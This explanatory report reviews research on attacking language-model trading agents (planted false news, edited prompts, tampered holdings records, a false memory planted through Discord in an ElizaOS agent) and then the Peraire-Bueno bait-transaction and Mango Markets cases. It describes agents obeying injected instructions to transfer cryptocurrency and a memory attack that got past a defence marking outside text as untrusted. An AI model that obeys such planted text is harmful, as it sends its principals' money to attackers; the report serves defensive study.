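GPT-4o could compare fake indicators with the real ones in its input, but nothing there contradicted a fabricated report of an arrest, so such reports still worked. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, never acted on fabricated events for two stocks it did not own, but such events changed 33% to 100% of its decisions for three stocks it already owned.

The overall 45% for GPT-5 is a rough figure, based on 25 combinations of message and stock, each run three times. The researchers could not reduce GPT-5's randomness, so they used its most common answer in three runs without an attack as the baseline. They report no other attack-free runs for this model, so some of the changes in its answers may be ordinary variation.

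Oddly, the main tests explicitly marked the added text as adversarial, so Wang and Saxena ran another test in which the false item appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed. This test used three stocks and the 12 messages that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | Marked as adversarial | Unmarked headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
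| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

The result for Claude shows that a narrow safety test can mislead, because a broker that tested Claude only with marked text would have concluded that it was immune. The mark and the item's position changed together, so the experiment does not show which mattered.

Removing the mark might also have helped the instruction-style attacks, but the researchers tried this only with false news, so the size of the gap between 61.7% and 13.8% is uncertain. They tested three small models and only one large reasoning model of the kind a wealthier customer might use, GPT-5.

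### Other tests of planted news

Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Track or Follow?*, found a similar gap between false facts and instructions in a very different system, which manages a portfolio of large US companies and trades once a week. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each news item and answers fixed questions about it, such as whether the news will help or harm the company. Ordinary code then combines the answers with prices and company accounts to choose the stocks.

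Fabricated facts got a stock into the portfolio in 22.5% of attempts, and planted press releases did so in 31.5%. Open and hidden instructions were each tried 173 times and never worked. The design probably helped block them, because the model could only choose from listed answers and was asked whether the text contained instructions. Without such safety questions, open instructions succeeded in 5.6% of attempts and hidden ones in 4.4%.

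These rates are not comparable with the 61.7% because Feng and colleagues counted a success only if the stock entered the portfolio, and they attacked only stocks that were already fairly close to being chosen. False reports of serious problems, intended to halve or remove an existing holding, worked in 57% of attempts.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, used almost the same success measure as Wang and Saxena but found a much lower rate, 26.67%. Their program makes small changes to real news, tests which ones affect the agent, and favours those types of change in later rounds. The agent traded Bitcoin over 60 days in March and April 2023, so the rate corresponds to 16 changed decisions, only three more than the best of three older methods.

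AutoRedTrader can also add a psychological bias, such as overconfidence, to the agent's own instructions, so it is not a pure test of false news. Someone who can only post on the internet could not change those instructions. Without the added bias, the program changed 14 decisions.

The lower rate does not necessarily mean that this agent was safer, because AutoRedTrader's text had to stay close to a real article and be hard to detect, whereas Wang and Saxena could invent dramatic events. The agent also had a memory of earlier news, so one changed decision could have affected later ones.

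### Gains and losses

Wang and Saxena's agent usually lost little money when given false news, and sometimes made more than it would have without it. They tested it on six stocks over two months, with $10,000 of capital and $10,000 of credit. On average, a single false report raised the account's final value by $30 if it encouraged buying and by $125 if it encouraged selling.

Daily false reports had larger effects. Those that encouraged buying left the account $1,309 better off on average than without an attack, mainly because the stocks tended to rise. The gain was $4,904 for Micron and averaged $590 for the other five stocks. The account's largest fall from its peak also grew by 7.9 percentage points, so its owner took more risk. False reports that encouraged selling cost the account $309 on average.

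AutoRedTrader shows even more clearly that a trading agent's returns are a poor measure of whether it has been deceived. The agent earned 23.50% without an attack and 22.27% under AutoRedTrader's attack. The three older attack methods also changed the agent's decisions, but they raised its return to between 40% and 53%.

None of these experiments shows an attacker making a profit. Wang and Saxena argue that any changed decision is valuable to an attacker, who could take a position first. This would be profitable only if the agent's trade moved the price enough to cover the attacker's costs. They estimate that one agent's order, worth about $16,000, would lose at most $5 to $20 through its own effect on the price, and less in large companies' shares. Many agents reacting to the same report could have a bigger effect, but the backtest did not simulate this.

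### Several agents in place of one

Some developers divide the work among several language-model agents. Wang and Saxena compared three such arrangements with the single agent, using eight stocks and one message of each of the five types of false information:

| Arrangement | Success rate | Success rate against its own undisturbed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to a trader | 28% | 31% |
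| Three analysts report to an aggregator, which advises a trader | 9% | 10% |
| Three analysts debate for two rounds before a trader decides | 74% | 84% |

The analysts in the last two arrangements covered company finances, price patterns and market sentiment. The aggregator compared their separate reports and gave the trader a cautious summary. In the debate, the analysts read one another's views, and the false claim came to look like a consensus. Adding agents therefore helped only when one of them was assigned to check the others.

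The aggregator did not remove the false story, which still appeared in at least one agent's output in every run, but the trader did not act on it. It is unclear whether the trader would also have ignored an important true report. Wang and Saxena report a false-alarm rate of about zero for the aggregator, but they measured it on an ordinary news feed, where the agents planned to trade only one of the eight stocks. A system that ignored all dramatic news would have scored just as well. The test also did not include messages designed to get past the aggregator.

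### Why the words are not enough

A text filter accepts or rejects a report based only on its words, but whether the report is true depends on events outside the text. The same sentence about an arrest can be true on one day and false on another, and the filter will give the same result both times.

Suppose 1,000 alarming reports include 50 false ones, and the true and false reports have the same mix of styles. A style-based filter that rejects 40 of the false reports, or 80%, would also reject about 80% of the 950 true ones, or 760. The agent would lose most of the news it was supposed to trade on. Removing sources and urgent wording from every report would not solve this, because true reports of breaking news contain them too.

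The argument is weaker if false reports have a recognisable style. Lu and Zhang tested a filter that rejects text that is unusually predictable to a language model, as machine-written text often is. It removed every false article and only 5% of real news. When they generated the false articles with more randomness, the filter caught only 31% of them. Such a filter can therefore catch a careless attacker, but it does not check whether a claim is true. Wang and Saxena did not test a text filter, so their case against such filters rests on this reasoning and on the test in which they removed the credibility cues.

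Adding irrelevant news to the agent's feed does not help either. The false report still succeeded every time when the researchers added up to 240 general headlines. They did not add true reports that contradicted the false one, which is probably the most important missing test. In practice, a company or journalist might deny a false report of an arrest within minutes, and an agent that read the denial might behave quite differently.

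### Checking sources and limiting trades

Wang and Saxena recommend source attestation, independent corroboration and limits on trades based on unverified news, but they did not test these measures. None of the 15 academic trading systems in their earlier review, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), both verified where a news item came from and checked it against other outlets' reports.

Source attestation means acting only on claims that the company has officially issued, for example in a filing with the SEC. It would keep an agent from trading on an earnings announcement invented by a stranger. It works less well for news of an arrest, which the company may not be the first to announce, and it would make the agent ignore true rumours as well as false ones. A digital signature proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. The US energy secretary's false post about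 an oil tanker, for instance, came from his real account.

A publisher's name on an article is much weaker evidence of its origin than a digital signature. Lu and Zhang limited one forecaster to the 2,000 most common publishers in their archive, which cut the success rate of false articles from 74% to 14%, about the level of random variation. When the false articles carried the names of accepted publishers, the rate rose to 77%. A program outside the language model would have to verify each article's origin.

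Corroboration requires several independent sources to agree, so counting reports is not enough. One person can post under several names, and news outlets copy one another. Lu and Zhang also had a model make a separate forecast from each article and then take the median. A single false article then had almost no effect, and the attack succeeded 18% of the time. Five false articles raised the success rate to 52% because they outnumbered the real ones. For some claims, an agent could avoid this problem by checking the original record. It could check a reported trading halt, for instance, against the exchange's own data.

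Past prices are another source that a false article cannot alter. Liu and colleagues gave their Bitcoin agent a summary of recent prices and of what had followed similar periods in the past. AutoRedTrader then changed 11 of the agent's decisions, compared with 16 without the summary. The improvement was small and the test was short, and prices are a poor check on news that has just broken.

Wang and Saxena suggest a position limit, which would restrict how much any one unverified report can change the portfolio. If their agent could commit only 10% of its $20,000 to a trade based on an unverified report, a 5% fall in the share price would cost it $100, compared with $800 on a $16,000 position. The limit would reduce gains in the same proportion when the news was true. It would also have to cover all unverified reports together, or an attacker could get around it by posting several.

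Feng and colleagues built and tested a stricter version. Their system first scores each stock using only prices, company accounts and other data that the news cannot change. It then calculates

final score = trusted score + news score

and keeps the news score between −κ and +κ, where κ is twice the standard deviation of the trusted scores that week. If the standard deviation is 0.1, for example, news can raise or lower a stock's score by at most 0.2.

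That is a wide range, so the system's other rules probably matter more. The portfolio normally holds 20 stocks, and news can add a stock only if it ranks in the top 30 on the trusted data. News cannot increase a holding beyond the size that the trusted data support, or remove any of the ten highest-ranked stocks without other evidence of trouble, such as a serious regulatory filing or a sharp fall in price.

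The researchers ran 8,912 checks with a simulated reader that gave the worst possible answers, and the system never broke its entry or removal rules. False reports could still halve a holding in one of the top ten stocks. The limits also assume that the attacker cannot alter the price data.

Wang and Saxena worry that extra checks take time, during which news loses its trading value. A slow trader may already have missed much of that value. Among the earnings stories that Feng and colleagues matched to official filings, 72% appeared after the filing, typically about half an hour later. The model's judgments had a correlation of 0.119 with share returns over the day of the event and the day after, but only 0.023 with returns measured from the first trade after publication. Adding the language models' judgments did not improve the system's weekly ranking of stocks. An agent that trades shares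 in large companies once a week could therefore probably wait for confirmation without losing much money, but one that tries to trade within seconds of a headline could not.

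## Tampering inside language-model trading agents

Wang and Saxena's attacker could only publish text where an agent would read it. Other attacks target the agent's records of what it owns, the outside tools it calls for prices and news, or any reports it exchanges with other agents. Most of these attacks need access to the operator's system, but in one experiment a chat message was enough to plant a false memory.

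### From a false record to a wrong order

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides a trading agent into four components. Market intelligence collects prices and news, strategy formulation turns them into a plan, portfolio and ledger handling tracks cash and holdings, and trade execution sends the orders. The researchers attacked the first three components and listed threats to execution, such as delayed orders, but did not test them.

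The experiments used two kinds of agent. An adaptive agent chooses its own tools and steps, while a procedural agent always analyzes, decides and executes in that order. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 Nasdaq stocks at recorded prices from October 2025, without fees. Each run included only one attack.

The most damaging attack altered the function that reports the procedural agent's holdings, so that it always showed a fixed number of shares in a chosen stock. A separate log kept the true figure. Suppose the agent owns no shares of the stock, but the function reports ten. The agent decides to halve the holding and sells five. Since it has none, this is a short sale, and it now owes five shares. At the next decision the function reports ten again, so the agent sells five more.

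After 20 such orders, the agent owes 100 shares. The sales have raised its cash from $5,000 to $15,000, but buying the shares back would cost $10,000, so the account is still worth $5,000. If the stock then rises by 30%, buying them back would cost $13,000 and the account would be worth only $2,000, although its cash balance would still be $15,000.

In the experiment, the short position grew in this way while the market rose, and the account fell from $5,000 to $1,928.82. Knight Capital's router had a similar fault that made it repeat orders that were already filled.

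A real account would probably have lost less. The agent's positions averaged about 6.5 times the value of its account, and a broker would normally demand more collateral or close the positions well before they grew that large. Comparing the agent's record with the broker's before each order would also have exposed the false figure, because the true log was intact.

The adaptive agent received the opposite false record, which always showed that it owned none of the stock. It kept buying and, because prices rose, gained 9.83%, compared with 7.81% without the attack. The same purchases would have caused a loss in a falling market.

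### Other attacks on the same agents

The table compares each agent's results without and with an attack. The largest fall is measured from the account's previous peak.

| Attack | Agent | Return | Largest fall | Largest share in one stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Adaptive | 11.59% → 5.26% | 4.67% → 4.92% | 80% → 77% |
| Reversed instructions | Adaptive | 7.81% → 0.89% | 2.33% → 8.12% | 39% → 100% |
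| Reversed instructions | Procedural | 0.91% → 0.57% | 1.59% → 1.83% | 19% → 16% |
| Invented past trades | Adaptive | 7.81% → 1.88% | 2.33% → 3.41% | 39% → 43% |
| Invented past trades | Procedural | 0.99% → −0.17% | 1.53% → 1.74% | 16% → 15% |
| False current holdings | Adaptive | 7.81% → 9.83% | 2.33% → 3.12% | 39% → 63% |
| False current holdings | Procedural | 0.91% → −61.02% | 1.59% → 91.97% | 19% → 100% |

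Only the fake news could come from someone without access to the operator's system. The researchers call the reversed instructions prompt injection, but they inverted the agent's trading signals by editing its own prompts. They invented trades by adding false entries, with realistic times and prices, to the agent's saved files to show that it had sold its holdings and bought other stocks.

Yan and colleagues conclude that procedural agents resist false information better than adaptive agents but are highly vulnerable to corrupted records. Their results don't firmly support either claim. The two agents received different false holdings, and the invented trades cost the adaptive agent more. Under fake news, the procedural agent gained 5.83%, which they call close to its normal result, but its undisturbed runs in the other tests gained only about 1%. Either the fake news raised its return or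 the runs used different settings.

Another attack replaced the server that supplied the adaptive agent's prices and social media posts. The false prices showed Microsoft and Apple falling by about 60% in a day, and the agent bought five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. The next day the false prices recovered, and the agent sold everything. On the third day it reported that it still owned the Apple shares.

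The agent's log recorded the purchases at the false prices. At real prices they would have cost about $4,800, more than the $2,639 the agent had, so a broker would have rejected at least some of them. The researchers blame the rapid price changes for the mistake on the third day. But language models can also lose track of their holdings without an attack, and one episode is not enough to tell which was the cause.

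### A false memory planted through Discord

An attacker may be able to change an agent's records without breaking in if the agent saves what strangers write to it. ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and use social media. It keeps a shared history of conversations with all users on all platforms and adds it to the language model's input. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* that bots built with ElizaOS manage more than $25 million.

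The researchers first tried ordinary prompt injection. They replied to an agent's post on X and asked it to send 0.001 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to "my other account". The agent complied, first with test currency and then with real money. Marking text from X as untrusted data, and instructing the model not to obey it, stopped this attack.

These precautions did not stop the researchers from planting a false memory. On the chat platform Discord, they sent a message containing an invented conversation in the format of the agent's saved history, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The invented conversation directed future transfers to the attacker's address. The agent answered only the question but saved the whole message. When someone on X later requested a transfer, the agent retrieved the false history and sent test currency to the attacker.

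Patlan and colleagues then built a benchmark of more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks, including transfers and trades. Instructions hidden in outside data almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced reasoning model tested. The benchmark inserts the false memory directly into the model's input, so the rate does not include failed attempts to plant one. The models tested date from early 2025 or before.

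Training a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples of false memories cut the attack's success rate from 85.1% to 1.7%. That test covered only single-step tasks, and an attacker could try false memories unlike those in the training examples. Keeping each user's history separate would prevent a stranger on Discord from redirecting someone else's transfer, however the false memory was worded.

### The theft from AIXBT

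On 18 March 2025, AIXBT, an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the agent's maintainer said an intruder had gained access to its dashboard, and the team then paused the dashboard and moved the keys. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* alleges that the intruder queued two fraudulent prompts instructing the agent to transfer the money.

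In this case, the maintainer reported that a deployed agent lost money through access to the operator's system, not through public text. The loss was a transfer rather than a bad trade. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the case along with a news report that an OpenAI employee's agent accidentally sent $442,000 to a beggar. Neither case confirms that an attacker has deceived a deployed agent into a losing trade.

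### Four roles in a trading team

Na and colleagues studied a team of agents modelled on TradingAgents, a system that imitates a trading firm. Analyst agents read prices, news and social media posts, and researcher agents argue for and against buying. A trader agent then proposes a decision, and a risk manager agent makes the final one. The tests used GPT-4.1 and covered Bitcoin and four large US stocks on 61 trading days in early 2026, for a total of 305 decisions.

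The researchers measured

success rate = decisions changed to the attacker's target ÷ decisions that were not already the target

| Role | Attack | Access needed | Target "sell" | Target "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | Fabricated text replaces 10% of articles | Public content | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social media analyst | Hidden instructions in 10% of posts | Public content | 29.8% | 24.0% |
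| Researcher | Orders to argue for one side whatever the data show | The agent's prompt | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | Orders to do the opposite of what the analysis suggests | The agent's prompt | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager | A fake executive order suspending risk controls | The agent's prompt | 95.5% | 98.9% |

The last attack nearly always worked, probably because no other agent reviewed the risk manager's decision. The low rate for the trader may mean that the risk manager corrected many of its proposals, but Na and colleagues did not test this. The table does not rank the roles by vulnerability, since each attack used a different method.

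The success rates for attacks through public content may include decisions that would have changed between runs anyway. The researchers repeated a sample of the attacks, but did not report how often a second run without an attack would have changed the decision. Adding hidden instructions to more posts did not steadily improve the attack. With "buy" as the target, it succeeded 24.0% of the time when 10% of posts contained hidden instructions, 19.1% at 40% and 26.8% at 80%.

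*Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, used the same four roles and matched attacks on six technology stocks. It also combined attacks and found they could spread through the team's decision process. The designs are too similar for this to count as strong independent confirmation.

### Votes, revisions and a single decision-maker

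To compare communication structures, Na and colleagues reduced the team to three analysts, covering the market, news and social media. The analysts could vote, revise their reports after reading one another's, pass information along a chain, or send separate reports to one decision agent. The table shows how often fabricated news articles changed the decision:

| Structure | GPT-4.1, "sell" | GPT-4.1, "buy" | Qwen3, "sell" | Qwen3, "buy" |
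|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Mutual revision | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| One decision agent | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

Voting did best in three of the four columns and worst in the other. In a vote of three, a deceived analyst needs only one other analyst to agree with it. With GPT-4.1, at least one of the other two already favoured buying on 44.6% of the days when the attack could change the decision, almost exactly the attack's success rate. Compromising two analysts raised the success rate to 68.7%.

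They also propose a rule of thumb for how well a false report survives:

score = (1 − p) ÷ (1 + k)

Here p is 1 if the agents vote and 0 otherwise, and k is the number of extra stages at which agents combine or revise reports. One decision agent scores 1, a chain 0.5, mutual revision 0.33 and voting 0. The rule assumes that each stage dilutes a false report, but an agent that trusts the report may repeat and strengthen it. Across the four structures, the score correlated with each model's average success rate at 0.85 or higher, but the correlation across individual runs was only 0.18. The researchers devised the rule after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new structures.

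The paper concludes that no structure is inherently robust, because the safest one changes with the model, the attack and the direction of the trade. The data support this for the four structures tested, but another structure might be more robust. Dividing the work among several agents still helped. With GPT-4.1 and "buy" as the target, attacks succeeded 29% to 48% of the time against the teams, compared with 70% against a single agent.

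### Negative posts about Apple

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that some ways of combining analysts' reports greatly reduced the effect of false social media posts. The agents traded Apple shares using data from November 2021. Three analysts covered social media, news and company finances, and one or more coordinators combined their reports. The attacker wrote only negative posts, which made up 15% to 75% of the posts the social media analyst read.

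The table shows the change in the month's return, in percentage points, averaged over five runs:

| Arrangement | GPT-4o-mini, 15% of posts | GPT-4o-mini, 75% | Qwen2.5-7B, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.2 | −5.4 | −4.7 |
| One coordinator | −0.6 | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| Two coordinators | −0.3 | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| One coordinator looks for good news, another for bad | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Three coordinators, with outlying views given less weight | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

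The researchers say the single agent was the most fragile with both models, but the team with one coordinator lost more in the last column. How a team weighs conflicting reports therefore seems to matter more than the number of agents. This fits Wang and Saxena's finding that an aggregator helped and a debate did not.

The attack needs only public content, but Sua and colleagues assumed that the posts would reach the analyst and did not measure how many an attacker would have to publish. Posts in random directions did little harm. The attacker never adapted to the defences, so the results do not show how well the better arrangements would withstand posts designed to defeat them.

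### How far to trust the simulated losses

Apart from the small test transfers and the AIXBT theft, these results come from backtests. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, checked 18 papers on language-model trading against six reporting criteria:

- when each piece of information became available
- whether the model could have learned about the test period in training
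- how the researchers chose the assets
- what trading would have cost
- how they chose the reported settings and handled random variation
- whether they tested different market conditions

No paper fully met any of the first five. According to the review's text, four papers met the last, but its table lists six. The reviewers chose the papers by hand and judged them only on what they reported, so the review shows that evidence is missing, not that the reported profits were false.

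An attack study avoids some of these problems by comparing two runs on the same data. If both runs leave out the same trading costs, the omission largely cancels out, unless the attack changes how often the agent trades. In Yan and colleagues' study, reversed instructions raised the adaptive agent's trades from 47 to 391. At $1 per trade, the extra trades would have cost $344, or almost 7% of the starting capital, so the backtest probably understated the damage.

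A model's memory of past markets can also affect the measured loss. GPT-4o-mini's training data probably covered November 2021, the month used in the Apple test. If the model had learned how Apple's shares performed, the undisturbed agent could have profited from hindsight, and part of the measured loss would be the loss of that advantage. In *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, Jeon checked for this by hiding company names and stock symbols from the agents. Na and colleagues avoided the problem by using only data from after their models' training.

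These results depend on the test period. Without an attack, the voting team using GPT-4.1 beat buying and holding the same assets by 12.27 percentage points. Fabricated articles that encouraged buying reduced this lead to 0.27 points. The team had chosen "hold" in 293 of 305 decisions, so it had probably gained its lead by staying out of falling markets. In a rising market, the same attack might have increased its profit.

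Changed decisions are also a poor measure of money lost. The fake executive order changed 97.2% of the risk manager's decisions, but the average attempt cost $43 on a $100,000 account, and the median successful attack cost nothing. In this backtest, a buy order had no effect if the account was already fully invested. Xu and colleagues recommend treating changed decisions, breaches of an investor's rules and financial losses as separate outcomes. The experiments are much better evidence of the first two than of a real agent's financial losses.

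## Bait transactions against cryptocurrency trading bots

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from cryptocurrency trading bots in roughly 12 seconds. They used bait transactions, which are trades meant to make the bots trade in response. The bots followed rules their owners had programmed, and prosecutors did not allege any attack on a machine-learning model. The losses were real, unlike the simulated ones in most experiments on trading agents. US prosecutors called the scheme fraud, but a judge acquitted both men in November 2026.

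### How bots trade around pending transactions

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A trader sends out a signed transaction, which usually waits in a public queue called the mempool until it enters the next batch of transactions, called a block. While it waits, anyone can see what the trader wants to buy. BTC-Echo's *Ethereum* explains that "sandwich" bots search the mempool for large purchases, buy the same token just before them and sell just afterwards at the higher price.

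Many of these trades go through a pool of two currencies instead of an order book. In a common design, the pool sets its price so that

dollars in the pool × tokens in the pool = a constant

Suppose a pool holds $100,000 and 10,000 tokens, which makes the constant one billion and the price about $10. A user offers to spend $100,000 and accepts any price. Ignoring fees, a bot could do the following:

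| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 10,000 | |
| Bot spends $900,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Bot gets 9,000 tokens |
| User spends $100,000 | 1,100,000 | 909 | User gets 91 tokens |
| Bot sells 9,000 tokens | 100,917 | 9,909 | Bot gets $999,083 |

The bot makes about $99,000, and the user gets 91 tokens instead of the 5,000 they would have received without the bot. Real users can limit this loss by setting a minimum number of tokens they will accept. The bot also takes a risk, because it spends $900,000 before the user's purchase goes through.

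Profits of this kind, which depend on the choice and order of transactions in a block, are known as maximal extractable value, or MEV.

### Validators and relays

Every 12 seconds, Ethereum selects a validator, a participant who has deposited ether as security, to propose the next block. Most validators use a program called MEV-Boost to leave block assembly to specialist builders. A bot's owner can send a builder a private bundle containing the bot's purchase, the user's transaction and the bot's sale, on condition that either all three execute in that order or none does.

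A validator who could read the bundle before signing the block could steal the trade. To prevent this, a relay, an intermediary between builders and validators, shows the validator only the block's header, a short summary, and releases the contents after the validator signs the header. A validator who signs two different blocks for the same turn pays a penalty and loses its place in the network.

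The builder, not Ethereum, enforces the all-or-nothing condition. Each signed transaction is valid on its own, so anyone who obtains the bundle and controls the next block can execute the bot's purchase without its sale.

### The trap

Prosecutors said that the brothers planned the operation for months. According to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts 'Code Is Law' on trial*, they set up two companies while preparing their validators. When one of those validators was due to propose a block, the brothers sent out eight bait transactions. According to DL News, bots belonging to three traders responded with bundles that would sandwich these transactions.

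A relay named Ultrasound then offered the brothers' validator a block containing the bundles. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* reports that the validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero, so the block could never be valid. The relay released the contents without checking those fields.

Ethereum rejected the invalid block, which allowed the brothers to publish another. The new block kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens from the brothers' own holdings.

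In the worked example, an attacker who already owned 9,000 tokens could sell them right after the bot's purchase and receive the bot's $900,000. The pool would return to $100,000 and 10,000 tokens, and the bot would get only about $47,000 if it then sold its own 9,000 tokens. The bot loses this much because it spent nine times the dollars the pool originally held on a token that few other people are buying. The real bots also ended up with nearly worthless tokens.

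The brothers' validator paid a penalty of about 1 ether, then worth $1,800. This was less than 0.01% of the $25 million, too little to have deterred them.

The scheme required a validator, a stock of the right tokens and a flaw in the relay's software, and the brothers had to wait for their validator's turn. But they did not have to change anything inside the bots, unlike the researchers who planted false memories in cryptocurrency agents. The bots bought ahead of any sufficiently large purchase, and the brothers could trigger this behavior whenever they liked.

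### Is it fraud to deceive a bot?

The U.S. Department of Justice announced charges on 15 May 2024 against two brothers accused of stealing $25 million in cryptocurrency by attacking the Ethereum blockchain (IRS, *Two brothers arrested for attacking the Ethereum blockchain and stealing $25 million*, 2024). The charges were wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*). They later included conspiracy to receive stolen property. This was the first federal case over this type of scheme.

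At the trial, which opened in October 2025, prosecutors described a "bait and switch" that relied on "tricks and deception". They also noted that the brothers afterwards refused to return the money and moved it through several digital wallets, and they cited online searches such as "how to wash crypto". Foreign authorities froze $3 million of the money.

The defence replied that Ethereum has no central authority and that financial incentives guide its users. It argued that the brothers had merely outsmarted predatory bots and had promised the bots' owners nothing. Blockworks reported that one of the brothers' lawyers compared the scheme to stealing a base in baseball.

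The jury could not agree on a verdict after nearly four weeks. In a note to the judge, quoted in Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*, jurors wrote, "Some cried. Many have not slept." Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025, and prosecutors asked for a new trial in 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. Peraire-Bueno*. In December 2025, an industry group, the DeFi Education Fund (2025), submitted a proposed brief supporting acquittal.

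Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges on 16 November 2026. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement important enough to influence the person who receives it. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) and the news reports set out why she found none:

- The bait promised the bots nothing. Nobody who puts a transaction in the public queue agrees to be sandwiched, and the bait transactions did execute, less than a minute later.
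- Prosecutors had not shown that a validator's signature is a promise to publish a valid block. It could equally be a commitment to propose the block or pay the penalty.
- The relay never checked the two false fields, so they could not have influenced what it did.
- Ethereum had no terms of use that bound the brothers. Spoofers, by contrast, trade on regulated markets whose rules forbid what they do.

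An awkward consequence of the argument about the unchecked fields is that the less a program checks, the harder it is to prove that false data deceived it. The relay did depend on the signature as a whole, though, because it would not have released the block without one. Clarke's conclusion therefore relies heavily on her view of what a signature promises. Prosecutors had argued that validators owe the network honest behaviour. According to Protos' *Code is Law*, Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy advocacy group, had worried that this theory would let the government write its own code of conduct for validators.

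Clarke did not rule that software cannot be deceived, or that the brothers had acted properly. She said the question was not whether their conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. Her comparison with spoofing suggests that someone who baited trading programs on a regulated exchange could be guilty even if no person saw the bait.

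The acquittal is probably final. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits defendants after a jury has failed to agree.

### Mango Markets

Clarke relied partly on an earlier ruling about Avraham Eisenberg, who withdrew about $110 million from Mango Markets in October 2022. Mango was a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out transactions automatically. It let customers borrow against their positions, which it valued at current market prices. Eisenberg held a position that gained value when the price of Mango's token, MNGO, rose. He drove up the price by trading on other platforms, then borrowed against the gain.

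Suppose a program lends up to half the value of a customer's position. A position in 100 million tokens at 4 cents is worth $4 million and supports a loan of $2 million. If the customer pushes the price to 40 cents, the program values the position at $40 million and lends $20 million. The customer can then keep the $20 million and never repay it, leaving the platform with a position worth about $4 million once the price falls back.

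Mango's program used a price at which people were actually trading. Comparing several price feeds, which helps against a dishonest broker, would therefore have given less protection, especially if the attacker was buying on several exchanges. An average price over many hours would have been harder to move. The program could also have refused large loans against a token whose price a single trader could push up so far.

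Eisenberg admitted what he had done but said it was legal, and he returned $67 million under a settlement, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation. On 23 May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that he had made a false representation to Mango. The judge also vacated the other two convictions, mainly because prosecutors had not shown that the case belonged in a New York court. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that prosecutors could still pursue those two charges.

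The ruling only partly supports the idea that "code is law", meaning that any transaction a program permits is legitimate. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that what Mango's code allowed was relevant only to Eisenberg's dealings with Mango. The judge assessed his trades on other platforms by their effect on the wider market.

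Prosecutors have appealed Eisenberg's acquittal, arguing that the judge ignored critical evidence and that his decision would "unsettle traditional understandings of fraud", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They can appeal because a jury had already convicted him, so a successful appeal would restore that verdict without a second trial. It would also remove some of the support for the Peraire-Bueno ruling, although the brothers would probably be safe.

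### What could have prevented the losses

A bot can simulate its trades before sending them by running the whole bundle on a copy of the blockchain's current state. This catches some traps, such as a token whose code prevents buyers from reselling it. Here, the simulation would have shown a profit because it would have included the bait. A more useful test would have replaced the bait with a large sale. Almost any sandwich would lose money in that test, so the test is mainly useful for showing how much the owner could lose.

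Private order routes protect ordinary users from sandwich bots by keeping their transactions out of the mempool. The bots were already sending their bundles privately, but were still exposed through a flaw in the relay, which could have stopped this attack by checking the two fields before releasing anything. Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots* (2024) reports that developers have since fixed the flaw.

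That check alone would not stop a validator from signing a valid header, reading the contents and racing to publish a different block. A relay can make this much harder by publishing the original block before it releases the contents to the validator. Most of the network would then probably have the original before the altered version arrived.

A loss limit that capped the size of each trade in advance would have helped most. A limit that stops trading after a loss would have acted too late, because the bots lost everything within one block. Stock exchanges can sometimes cancel mistaken trades, but Ethereum has no operator with that power.

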